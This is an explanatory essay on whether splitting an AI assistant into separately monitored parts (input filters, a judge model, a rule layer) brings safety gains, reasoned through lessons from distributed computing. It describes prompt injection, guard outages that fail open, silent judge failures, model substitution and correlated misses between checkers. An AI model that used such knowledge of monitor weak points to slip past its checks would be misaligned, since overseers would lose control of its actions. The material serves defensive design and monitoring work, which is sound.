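# Splitting an AI system into separately monitored parts: do the lessons of distributed systems predict safety gains?

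## What does splitting an AI system mean, and what does distributed computing predict?

Many AI products that look like one assistant are made up of several programs. The main one is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. Smaller models screen its inputs, ordinary code enforces fixed limits, and sometimes another model approves or refuses the LLM's proposed actions. Such a product is a *split system*. Its components exchange messages, and its operators can monitor each of them separately. The alternative is a *single integrated model*, whose safe behaviour comes from its own training, with no separate component checking it.

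Distributed computing studies programs that run on several machines and cooperate by sending messages. Engineers have learned over decades that a service spread across machines can survive the loss of one, but also has kinds of failure that a program on one machine never has. A split AI system also consists of separate parts that send each other messages, so it may have the same benefits and the same kinds of failure. Testing this requires an example, clearly defined terms and predictions precise enough to be proven wrong.

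### An assistant that reads email and pays bills

An assistant might have access to a user's mailbox and payment card. The user types, "Pay the plumber's invoice and tell him the money is on its way." The assistant has to find the right email, extract the amount ($240) and the account number, make the payment and send the reply.

Products like this are already on sale or free to use. In November 2026, Google began giving hundreds of millions of people a version of its Gemini assistant that works from their email and can make purchases, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) describes Muse, a similar agent from Meta that sends emails and makes payments through apps the user connects.

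In the first design, the assistant is a single integrated model. It receives one long text, its *context*, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the recent emails and a list of tools. A *tool* is a function outside the model, such as "send payment", that the model can call. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call with a payee and an amount. A thin layer of ordinary code executes whatever call the model returns.

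Nothing checks that call. Paying the right plumber the right sum depends on the model having learned in training to read invoices accurately, treat an email's contents as information, and take instructions only from the user. The best-known threat is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants text in an email or web page and the model follows it as if the user had written it. The single model's only defense is its training. The operator can log the model's input and output text but has no intermediate verdict to inspect, and any change to how the system handles suspicious email is a change to the same model that writes the replies.

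The split version divides the work among five components, two of which are guard models. A *guard model* is a separate model that classifies inputs, outputs or proposed actions as allowed or not. A *judge* is a guard model that consists of a general language model prompted to return a verdict on a proposed action. The *rule layer* is ordinary code that allows or blocks by fixed patterns. The *orchestrator*, which may be code or a model, decides which component runs next and what input it receives.

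| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request, then each component's reply | The input for the next component; at the end, an executed payment or a question to the user |
| Input filter (a guard model) | The text of each email, before the main model gets it | A label: clean or suspicious |
| Main model | The request, the screened emails, the list of tools | A proposed action: pay $240 to this account |
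| Rule layer | Payee, account and amount, as data fields | Allow, block, or refer to the judge |
| Judge | The user's request and the proposed action | Approve or deny, with a reason |

Suppose the rule layer holds a monthly spending cap of $500 and a list of people the user has paid before. The $240 payment is under the cap, but the plumber isn't on the list, so the rule layer refers the payment to the judge. The judge compares it with the request and approves it, and the orchestrator runs the payment tool. If the judge had denied it, the orchestrator would have passed the reason back to the main model for another attempt, or asked the user.

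Each place where one component passes information to another is an *interface*, which includes both what the sender passes on and what it leaves out. Companies have designed these interfaces differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, the input screen adds a warning to suspicious text but still passes the text to the main model. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier for the browsing agent in Google's Chrome that runs at the same time as the main model and blocks actions based on content it has flagged.

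The judges differ more in what they receive. Chrome's receives only metadata about the proposed action. Claude Code's receives the user's messages and the main model's tool calls, but not the model's own prose or any tool results. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the judge in Codex, the company's programming agent, works from a compact transcript that includes tool results but excludes the main model's hidden reasoning. The three systems handle denials more similarly. All of them return feedback to the main model and stop after repeated denials. Claude Code stops and turns to the human after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the turn after three in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

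*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a second model to judge the main agent's plans instead of having the agent judge its own. Developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate model call with a narrower job moves the decision away from that pressure, and engineers can test and improve the approval policy without changing the agent. A footnote adds that OpenAI also trains the main model to obey policy. This matters when comparing a split system with a single well-trained model, because the split system normally contains such a model too and adds checkers to it.

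A checker also covers only the interface where its designers put it. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer, so an agent in the middle could make a payment without triggering either. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the real-world effect, which in the email assistant is the payment tool.

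### Probes, between the two designs

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. An engineer could train one to flag when the email assistant is processing a planted instruction. A probe is in some respects a separate component, because it has its own training and output, and an operator can log that output or replace the probe without retraining the main model. But its only evidence about the email is the main model's computation, and it usually runs inside that computation, on the same hardware.

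This puts probes in the middle for most of what follows. A probe running in the same process cannot go offline while the main model carries on, and it avoids the cost of another full model call. It can still be wrong, though, and it depends on the main model representing the danger somewhere in its activations. If engineers copy the activations to another server for analysis, the probe turns into an ordinary remote component with an interface of its own. (The word has a looser use as well. Anthropic calls the input screen in Claude Code a "prompt-injection probe", but describes it as scanning tool outputs, which is the job of the input filter in the table.)

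### Why several machines differ from one

In the early 1990s, many software designers hoped to remove the distinction between local and distributed computing. A programmer would build an application out of "objects", bundles of data and code, and decide later which ones would run on the same computer and which on different continents. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing*, a report from Sun Microsystems Laboratories, that this could not work. They defined local computing as staying within one *address space*, the memory that a running program can read and write directly. Distributed computing makes calls to other address spaces, and the caller has no information about the recipient except which interface it supports. They named four differences between the two, each with a counterpart in the email assistant.

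**Latency** is the wait between a call and its reply. In 1994 a remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one. Waldo and colleagues thought this was the most obvious difference between the two but the least fundamental, since faster hardware and better placement of the parts might one day hide it. In the split assistant, the rule layer compares a few numbers and finishes almost at once. The judge has to run a language model over the request and the proposed payment, and the plumber isn't paid until it finishes. Designers have some control over this delay. OpenAI distinguishes blocking checks, which finish before the main model starts, from parallel checks, which run alongside it and save time but may leave the system with work it has to discard.

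**Memory access** also changes when a system is split. Within one address space, a program can pass a *pointer*, the location of some data, instead of the data itself. That location is meaningless in another address space. Separate models don't share memory either. The main model may have forty emails in its context while the judge has only what the orchestrator sent it. If the proposed payment carries the note "amount as agreed above", the passage it refers to is in the main model's context but not in the judge's. A conventional program that follows a bad pointer will often crash, which makes the error easy to notice, whereas a language model can supply a plausible reading of the missing passage and continue.

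**Concurrency** means that things happen at the same time, in an order no single part controls. Suppose the user has already spent $200 this month against the $500 cap. One copy of the main model proposes paying the plumber $240 while another proposes paying an electrician $150, and both proposals reach the rule layer before either payment has gone through. Each payment fits under the cap when checked against the $200 on record, but together they bring the total to $590. Programs with several threads on one computer have similar trouble, as Waldo and colleagues concede, but there the programmer can use the single operating system to help impose an order when one is needed. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes a familiar case from teams of programming agents, where one agent picks a bug from a list and starts on a fix that another finished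 ten minutes earlier. Access rules help with such conflicts, though *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a rule protects only the operations it covers.

The difference that matters most for safety is **partial failure**, in which one component fails while the rest keep running, perhaps without detecting the failure. On one machine, a crash either stops everything or leaves a trace that the operating system can detect. Across several machines, there may be no component that can determine what went wrong. For example, a caller can't distinguish a failed network link from a failed processor at the other end of it.

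The orchestrator sends the judge the $240 payment, and ten seconds pass without a reply. The judge may have crashed, it may be slow, or its approval may have been lost on the way back. If the code pays anyway, the system *fails open*, and if it holds the payment, the system *fails closed*. For security work, OpenAI's guide to human review recommends failing closed when a review times out. But a separate OpenAI library of ready-made checks lets the request continue by default when a check cannot run, a setting it calls "Fail-Safe Mode".

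Trying again, the third option, can repeat work that has already been done. Waldo and colleagues describe an application that puts jobs in a queue and keeps crashing on time-outs. Its programmer makes it retry until it succeeds, and then some jobs run two, three or four times, because earlier requests had gone through but the application had received no confirmation. The fix is to change the interface so that every request carries an identification number, which lets the queue recognise duplicates. Better queue software alone would not help. In the email assistant, the same mistake would repeat the payment, and the plumber would receive $480.

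Waldo and colleagues' historical case is NFS, Sun's system for reaching files on another machine over a network. NFS kept the file commands that programmers had designed for local disks, which don't depend on reaching a server. Administrators had to choose between two settings. One passed network errors to programs that weren't written to handle them, which could easily corrupt files. The other froze the programs until the server came back. Waldo and colleagues blamed the interface and argued that improving the parts behind it would not have fixed the problem. A judge that can return only "approve" or "deny" has the same defect, because a missing answer has to be treated as one or the other. OpenAI avoids this in Codex by reporting timeouts separately from denials and telling the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

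In a *gray failure*, a component passes its health checks but does its job badly, which is harder to notice than a component that stops responding. For example, a faulty update might wipe the judge's policy text. The judge would still answer within a second and in the correct format, so the monitoring page would show no problem while the judge approved every payment.

### How far the match goes

The comparison between language models and networked machines has had several independent proponents. The most explicit version comes from Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, who list four properties that the two share:

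- **Independence.** Each agent works from its own local context and has only a partial view of the whole task, as each machine has its own memory and no access to a global state.
- **Communication.** Agents coordinate by exchanging messages, as machines exchange packets.
- **Concurrency.** Several agents work at once, so they can act on stale information or overwrite each other's results.
- **Fallibility.** Agents stall or produce false statements that travel through the team. Machines crash, fall out of step or return corrupted data.

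The email assistant fits this list fairly well. Concurrency fits least, since the filter, main model, rule layer and judge mostly take turns, although there is some concurrency when checks run in parallel or the system handles several tasks at once. "Independence" here refers to separate memory and does not mean that the parts make different mistakes. Two copies of one model on two servers are independent in the sense of Mieczkowski and colleagues, but both may misread the same invoice in the same way.

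Guard models also serve a different purpose from the teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues had in mind. Those teams share out work, and the experiments timed groups of agents on programming tasks. A guard model exists to catch faults, so safety depends most on fault tolerance, the ability to keep working properly when a part fails. Mieczkowski and colleagues left this property to future research.

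They admit two mismatches. Machines communicate in fixed, formally specified protocols, while models send each other natural language, which can be ambiguous. A payment tool can reject an amount that is not a number, but no format check will reveal that "settle up with the plumber" meant this month's invoice to the sender and all outstanding invoices to the recipient. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that meaning can therefore drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step, and that classical theories of coordination have no equivalent for this.

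The other mismatch is in how components fail. Traditional models of distributed systems often assume well-defined failures, such as a machine that stops. A language model can fail by giving a fluent, well-formed answer whose content is wrong, and it may do so on one run but not the next. Distributed computing does have a theory of Byzantine faults, in which components return arbitrary wrong answers, but its guarantees assume a limit on how many components fail at once. There is no such limit for copies of one model or for models trained on much the same data.

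Agreement also works differently when the parts are language models. Consensus protocols such as Paxos let a group of machines commit permanently to one value, whatever that value is. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) objects that models keep revising their answers, so a majority in one round may be a coincidence that disappears in the next. A vote among three AI judges therefore gives a weaker guarantee of lasting agreement than a vote among three databases.

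Mieczkowski and colleagues think the mismatches make the analogy more useful, because a gap between prediction and observation shows where new theory is needed. That is a good reason for researchers to use it, but it helps someone building an email assistant less. They can use the classical results to decide where to look for problems, but they can't rely on the classical guarantees without testing whether they hold in the new system. Better models won't necessarily remove these problems. A post on the blog kirancodes argues that separate parties will find it hard to reach agreement however capable they are, because the classical impossibility results concern messages and timing.

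### The six predictions

Some of the predictions need words for a checker's mistakes. A *miss* lets a harmful item through, and a *false alarm* blocks a harmless one. The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful items that every checker in a system misses. For two checkers A and B,

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate on the items A missed).

If checkers A and B each miss 10 per cent of harmful payments and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of them. If B misses exactly the payments that A misses, the second factor is 1, so both still miss 10 per cent and B catches nothing that A missed. Such overlap often comes from a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail together because of something they share, such as training data, a specification or a server.

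Splitting a system also lets designers withhold access from some of its parts. The component that reads a stranger's email need not be able to trigger payments, whereas a single integrated model does both with the same network. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Muse's main agent uses substitute tokens instead of seeing passwords or payment details directly, while a second agent, Sentinel, monitors its outside connections. Users can restrict Muse's permissions to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Chrome's design likewise separates the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also click and type.

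| | Prediction | In the email assistant | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts fail separately, so every caller needs a plan for a missing or wrong reply. | The judge goes silent while the payment tool still works. | Systems with no such plan stay as safe during faults as at other times. |
| 2 | Redundancy helps only as far as failures are independent. | A second judge built on the same model approves the same forged invoice. | Closely related checkers rarely miss the same items. |
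| 3 | Every boundary costs time and computing. | The plumber's payment waits for the filter and the judge. | Added checks leave delay and expense unchanged. |
| 4 | Every boundary hides information. | The judge cannot tell whether the account number came from the invoice or from nowhere. | Cutting what a checker receives never costs it a detection. |
| 5 | Errors cross interfaces unless something stops them. | The main model misreads $240 as $420, and every later component works from $420. | Later components usually correct bad inputs without any dedicated check. |
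| 6 | Narrow permissions limit damage. | A hijacked main model with no access to the card can propose a payment but cannot make one. | Compromised components do as much harm with narrow permissions as with broad ones. |

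## What happens when a guard model is down, slow or silently wrong?

*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) cites an eight-hour outage of Microsoft's Office 365 mail service as an example of the damage a partial failure can do. The outage happened because the mail server's anti-virus module, which did much the same job as a guard model, got stuck on a suspicious message.

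According to the first prediction, parts fail separately, so every caller needs a plan for a missing or wrong reply. A guard may give no answer, answer too late, or give a wrong answer on time and in the right format. A caller can detect the first two failures with a timeout, but the third looks like normal operation.

### How parts of ordinary software fail

Lou and colleagues collected 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five widely used open-source systems, including the Apache web server and the Cassandra database. They sampled at random from bug reports marked critical and excluded any case where the whole process had crashed. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how common partial failures are relative to crashes, but it gives a good picture of what they look like.

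In 48 of the 100 cases, some function got stuck while the rest of the process kept running, often still answering its health check. In 17, an operation became so slow that it was barely usable. Another 13 left a "zombie" module, which had dropped out of its normal loop or kept going after an error it could not tolerate. In 15, the process silently lost data, corrupted data or produced wrong results. In 68 cases, the faulty process did not recover until someone restarted or repaired it. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours.

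A health check can be misleading. In an example from the slides for Lou and colleagues' study, an engineer checked whether ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate, was OK. It returned "IMOK" and reads worked, but every attempt to write data was timing out.

The three most common causes were errors that the code didn't catch, calls that blocked forever, and faulty error handling, which together made up 48 per cent of cases. All three concern what a program does when something it relies on goes wrong. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) had earlier examined 198 failures in five distributed data systems. Among the catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users, 92 per cent came from mishandling an error that the software had already signalled. Some of the error handlers were empty or contained only a note to write the code later.

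None of these systems contained a guard model. But an orchestrator is often ordinary code that calls remote services, so I expect the finding about error handling to carry over better than most.

 The code that runs when the judge fails to reply is also code that almost never runs, which makes its mistakes easy to overlook.

### No answer

Suppose the email assistant's main model is available 99.9 per cent of the time and its judge 99.5 per cent, with unrelated outages. If the system fails closed, a request succeeds only when both are up:

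0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.994

If the system fails closed, availability falls to about 99.4 per cent, and about 60,000 of 10 million daily requests go unanswered, compared with 10,000 for the main model alone. If it fails open, availability stays at 99.9 per cent, but about 50,000 requests a day get an unchecked answer.

Adding guards in series, so that each request has to pass all of them, changes both figures. The table assumes each guard is up 99.5 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others.

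| Guards | Availability, failing closed | Unanswered per day, failing closed | Answered with at least one check missing, failing open | Answered with no check at all, failing open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 60,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 110,000 | 100,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 98.4% | 159,000 | 149,000 | about 1 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 257,000 | 247,000 | practically none |

The last column makes failing open with several guards look very good, but that result depends heavily on the guards failing independently. If all the guards run on one server and go down together, 50,000 requests a day get no check, however many guards there are. When the system fails closed, shared outages help, because five guards that always go down together reduce availability no more than one does.

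Extra parts can reduce availability in ordinary networks too. StorageMojo's *How high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017) takes this point from a Microsoft study of cloud failures. A large request may cross many network switches, and one switch that silently drops data can delay the whole request. Each added switch is another that could fail this way.

If one request in a thousand is harmful and the guard normally misses 10 per cent of those, it lets through about 1,000 harmful requests a day while working as designed. Failing open during outages, which lets 50,000 requests through unchecked, adds only about 45 harmful ones. That is a decent argument for failing open in a low-stakes chat product if harmful requests arrive evenly through the day. But an outage of 0.5 per cent is about seven minutes a day, and someone who notices it can send harmful requests then. The argument is also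 weak for payments, because a wrong payment may be impossible to reverse and a short delay usually does little harm. Failing closed has a security problem too, since anyone who can make the guard fail or raise false alarms can block legitimate users.

Microsoft chose to have its Azure content filter fail open. The filter is a set of classifiers that screen prompts and answers for harmful content when developers use OpenAI's models through Azure. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has status code 200, the standard web code for success, and the usual marker that the model finished its answer. The only sign that the filter failed is an error object in the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check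 for this object. An October 2024 version of the page, titled *Content filtering*, already had the same rule.

So an application that checks only the status code will pass unfiltered text to its users during an outage without detecting the failure. The main model's training still applies, but the separate check is gone. This fairly directly supports the first prediction, that the developer needs a plan for outages and that the default without one is less protection.

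Even a developer who has read the advice could check the wrong field. The overview puts the error under `content_filter_results`, while Microsoft's page for its wider range of Foundry models uses `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Code that checks only the wrong name will miss the error and continue. Simulating a filter outage is the safest way to test how the application responds.

Some suppliers leave more of the choice to the customer. WSO2's gateway software, which can run Azure's content checks between an application and a model, lets administrators configure error handling separately for requests and responses.

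Claude Code mostly fails closed. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes two ways of running its action classifier. In the newer one, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. If the server doesn't review the session, Claude Code goes back to making its own classifier requests. If the server does review the session but Claude Code receives no verdict on an action, it denies the action. This can happen even when the classifier is working, because a customer's own gateway can cut the response short.

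The right next step depends on why the verdict is missing, and Claude Code handles the causes differently. The table covers its requests to the classifier itself and the review of work done by a *subagent*, a helper the main agent starts for part of a task.

| Problem | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier overloaded or unreachable | The action does not run | Retry after a few seconds, or do read-only work meanwhile |
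| Classifier's reply is unreadable | The action does not run | Retry, which usually works |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | The action does not run | Move on to other tasks, since a retry would hit the same filter |
| Conversation too long for the classifier | The user gets a prompt to approve or deny; in an unattended run without one, the action does not run | Shorten the conversation |
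| Classifier unavailable to review a subagent's finished work | The main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work | Check the work before acting on it |

In the last row, the system fails open with a warning. By then the subagent's actions have gone through their own checks, so the remaining risk is in what the main agent does with the report.

Failing closed interrupts less work here than you would expect from the 99.4 per cent calculation, because much of the agent's work doesn't need the classifier. Claude Code can usually read files and edit those in the project folder during an outage. A similar assistant for email could keep sorting messages and drafting replies while the judge was down, and hold only the payments.

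Anthropic's error reference also lists problems in earlier versions that resemble those in Yuan's collection. When a separate safety filter refused the classifier's request, Claude Code returned the same message as for a genuine block and counted the refusal towards the limit on repeated denials. The main agent could not distinguish an action judged unsafe from one that had not been assessed. In another case, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every checked action until the token was refreshed. Later versions refresh the token and retry once.

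The token problem is a small, documented guard outage that started on the caller's side. Users notice outages like that because their work stops. When a fail-open filter goes down, users still get normal-looking answers, so public complaints are a poor guide to how often these filters go down.

### A late answer

The orchestrator needs a limit on how long it waits for the judge. If the limit is ten seconds, a verdict that takes twelve is no more use than no answer, even if it is correct. A longer limit saves some of those verdicts but makes every real outage slower to detect. Microsoft applies the same rule to a slow filter as to one that is down, so if heavy traffic slows the filter, many requests could go unchecked.

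A service may also slow down without any change in traffic. In one of Lou's cases, a Cassandra upgrade raised read times from 6 milliseconds to more than 100. A health check with a long timeout would have passed throughout.

Retrying requests can keep an overload going. *Lecture 5 Failures*, a set of university slides, summarises work by Bronson and colleagues (2021) on *metastable failures*, in which a system gets stuck in a state where it makes no progress. A trigger adds load or reduces capacity, and the failure continues after the trigger is removed because something else, often retries, sustains it.

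For example, suppose a judge can handle 300 checks a second and normally receives 200. If it stalls for ten seconds, a queue builds up and requests start timing out. Each caller retries once, so the judge receives 400 checks a second. That exceeds its capacity even after the stall ends, so the queue keeps growing, new requests time out, and their callers retry them too. The judge uses all its capacity on checks whose callers have already given up. A fail-closed system then blocks almost everything, while a fail-open system lets almost everything through unchecked.

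Raising capacity above 400 would end this overload, as would dropping the old requests or making callers retry less often. Claude Code retries temporary failures in its model requests up to ten times, with increasing waits between attempts. When it denies an action because it has no verdict, it sometimes pauses before returning the denial, to delay the agent's next attempt. It stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280, it denied such actions immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep asking.

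Retries can also repeat an action, as in Waldo's job queue. If a connection drops after the main model has completed a tool call, Claude Code keeps the completed part and doesn't resend the request, because that could run the same call twice.

### A normal answer that is wrong

Outages are probably the smaller problem. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the full pipeline missed 17 per cent of them. The sample is small, but take the figure at face value and suppose that the classifier is up 99.5 per cent of the time and fails open. The share of such actions that get through is then

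0.995 × 17% + 0.5% ≈ 17.4%

Even with the less safe policy, outages add only 0.4 percentage points. The other 17 points come from a classifier that is running, responding on time and returning valid verdicts.

Those misses are at least known. A gray failure is worse because performance changes without anyone finding out. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines the problem in Microsoft's Azure cloud and traces it to *differential observability*, meaning that different observers of one system get different evidence about its health. Typical cases include random packet loss, severe slowdowns and unreliable storage, which affect an application while the monitoring system detects nothing wrong.

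The judge that has lost its policy text but still answers promptly is an example of the same mismatch. A timeout tests whether an answer arrived and a format check tests whether the program can read it, but neither tests whether the plumber's account number was genuine.

A developer at LG Electronics ran into a mild version of this in January 2026. *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026) recounts that Azure's filter had been blocking some inputs as highly violent, including a request for the latest IT news. The same inputs then began to pass with a "low" rating, although the developer's team had not changed its settings. The old ratings look like false alarms, so the change may well have been an improvement. But the developer couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate or just less strict, and asked Microsoft. Microsoft closed the case with a published answer that supplied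 filter settings that blocked the prompts again but didn't explain what had changed.

#### The judge that was sometimes another model

The best-documented silent change comes from a research project, Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which tested a rule layer and several AI judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, mainly to find out whether they miss the same actions. Three of the judges were Claude models of different sizes, which Yang reached through a coding assistant. Each received the actions in 112 batches of about ten, and Yang's software recorded which model actually answered each call.

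For the largest of the three, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 50 of the 112 batches. The transcript showed a refusal before 12 of those batches and a change of version in two more. For the other 36, only the served-model field in the record of each call showed the substitution. The answers arrived normally and in the right format.

The substitutions weren't spread evenly either. The older model judged 79 per cent of the harmful actions in the collection on cloud services and similar infrastructure, but only 32 per cent in another. Comparing the judge's results on the two collections would therefore have meant comparing different mixtures of two models. Yang had assumed changes would be rare and planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most batches. That would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang dropped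 the rule and reported the deviation. Yang draws no conclusion about why the service switched models.

This happened in one project through one access route, so 50 in 112 is not an estimate of how often commercial guards change. But it shows that a caller can request one judge and get another without warning. A general name can also hide a change, because the supplier can point it at any version. Yang requested a DeepSeek judge under one such name, "deepseek-chat", and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered all 1,638 calls.

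Changing the version of a guard model can greatly change its errors. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, or 17 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, or under 4 per cent. But Sonnet 4.6 also blocked or flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, against 4 for Sonnet 5. The test conditions differed somewhat, though Yang attributes most of the gap in misses to the version. An operator who replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 without checking might think the new guard was excellent, because complaints about false alarms would almost stop.

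#### What can detect bad judgement

Better health checks help with some silent failures. Lou and colleagues built a tool that generates small watchdog programs, which run alongside the main program and imitate its risky operations. The watchdogs caught 20 of 22 reproduced failures, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, while the best handwritten detector caught 11. They check for operations that hang, slow down or raise errors. Catching silently wrong results generally requires a detailed specification of the correct ones. For a judge, that specification would be a complete account of which actions are harmful, which would make the judge unnecessary.

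Operators can, however, test the live judge on a limited set of cases whose right answers they already know, such as a forged invoice that it should reject and a genuine one that it should approve. Both kinds are necessary, because a judge that rejects everything would score perfectly on the forgeries. The test items should also take the same route as real requests. Lou's study warns that a detector with a different setup or different inputs may miss the failure, and a test sent directly to the model would not reveal that the orchestrator had stopped attaching the policy text.

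A few test cases are enough to detect a collapse in a judge's accuracy. If a healthy judge misses 10 per cent of forgeries and its errors on them are unrelated, it will approve three in a row only once in a thousand tries, so three approvals justify an alarm. Smaller changes take far more data to detect. An operator needs roughly 1,900 harmful test cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 12 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A single changed verdict is weak evidence that a judge has got worse, because verdicts also vary with how cases are presented. When Yang's three Claude judges saw a sample of cases one at a time instead of in batches, between 10 and 16 per cent of their verdicts changed.

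Recording the guard model's version on each call takes less work and can detect a substitution on the first affected call. The operator requests a specific dated version where the supplier offers one, logs the version that answered, and raises an alarm if the two differ. For a high-stakes action, the orchestrator could treat a verdict from an untested version as missing and block the action.

A guard model can behave differently even when its version string stays the same. Yang had two sets of verdicts recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6. On the same 379 harmless actions, one set contained 6 false alarms and the other 76. The instructions and the way the cases reached the model differed between the two sets. Operators therefore need to log changes to the prompt and the orchestrator as well as the model version, and rerun the known-answer tests after each change.

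A guard's tests can stop matching live traffic. Yang's rule layer missed about 6 per cent of harmful actions in two collections that its developers had used to build or patch it, and 52.9 per cent in a collection on cloud infrastructure, which its rules did not target. A test set drawn from the first two would still have shown a miss rate of about 6 per cent even if most live traffic had come to resemble the third. Lou's doctoral thesis describes Oathkeeper, a tool that uses past failures to catch silent errors in ordinary software as it runs. A similar, partial remedy for a guard is to add each newly discovered miss to the test set, along with regular samples of recent traffic labelled by hand.

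## Do separate checkers miss different things?

An operator who tests two judges on forged invoices learns how many forgeries each judge misses, but not whether both judges miss the same ones. According to the second prediction, the second judge's value depends on that overlap.

### How two checkers' mistakes combine

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for two checkers that receive the same input:

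joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' individual miss rates on harmful items. Their product, p₁p₂, is the joint miss rate if the checkers fail independently. ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. Each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch on every harmful item, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. A ρ of 0 means that a miss by one checker gives no information about the other. Multiplying ρ by the square root, which is the product of the two lists' standard deviations, converts the correlation into a share of items.

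If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful items, the square root is 0.09, so every 0.1 of correlation adds 0.9 percentage points to the joint miss rate. At ρ = 0.4, 4.6 per cent of harmful items get past both checkers, compared with 1 per cent if the checkers were independent. Correlation can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal. If one checker misses 10 per cent and the other 20 per cent, the maximum is 0.67, which occurs when the worse checker catches nothing that the better one misses.

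The joint miss rate is the system's miss rate only if either checker can block an item by itself. The system then misses fewer harmful items than a single checker would, because an item has to get past both, but it blocks more harmless ones, because a false alarm from either is enough. If both checkers must agree before the system blocks anything, it misses more harmful items and blocks fewer harmless ones. The table assumes that each checker misses 10 per cent of harmful items and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless ones, with the same correlation for both kinds of mistake.

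| Rule | Misses, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.4 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either may block | 1.0% | 4.6% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Both must agree to block | 19.0% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

When the checkers' errors are correlated, the shrinking column shrinks less and the growing column grows less. The growing column can matter more than it seems, because most traffic is harmless. If a service gets 10 million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, adding a second, independent checker that can block requests by itself stops another 900 harmful requests a day and blocks about 475,000 more harmless ones.

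If three checkers make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among them lowers misses to 2.8 per cent and false alarms to 0.7 per cent. Voting appealed to engineers for this reason long before guard models existed.

### What happened when people wrote the same program 27 times

Voting works well in hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the argument doesn't carry over directly to software, whose faults come from its design. Three computers running the same program will all hit the same bug. N-version programming was meant to solve this by having several teams write the program separately from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output.

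Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write the decision logic for a simple anti-missile system that judged from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

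Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Students at the two universities made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or the angle at an outer point is zero. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because the surrounding code differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson thought this might be because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves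 the common ones. They doubted that the specification was the cause, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But they had drawn a fairly modest conclusion in the original paper, that voting may still work but calculations based on independence will overstate how well.

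#### The same experiment with coding agents

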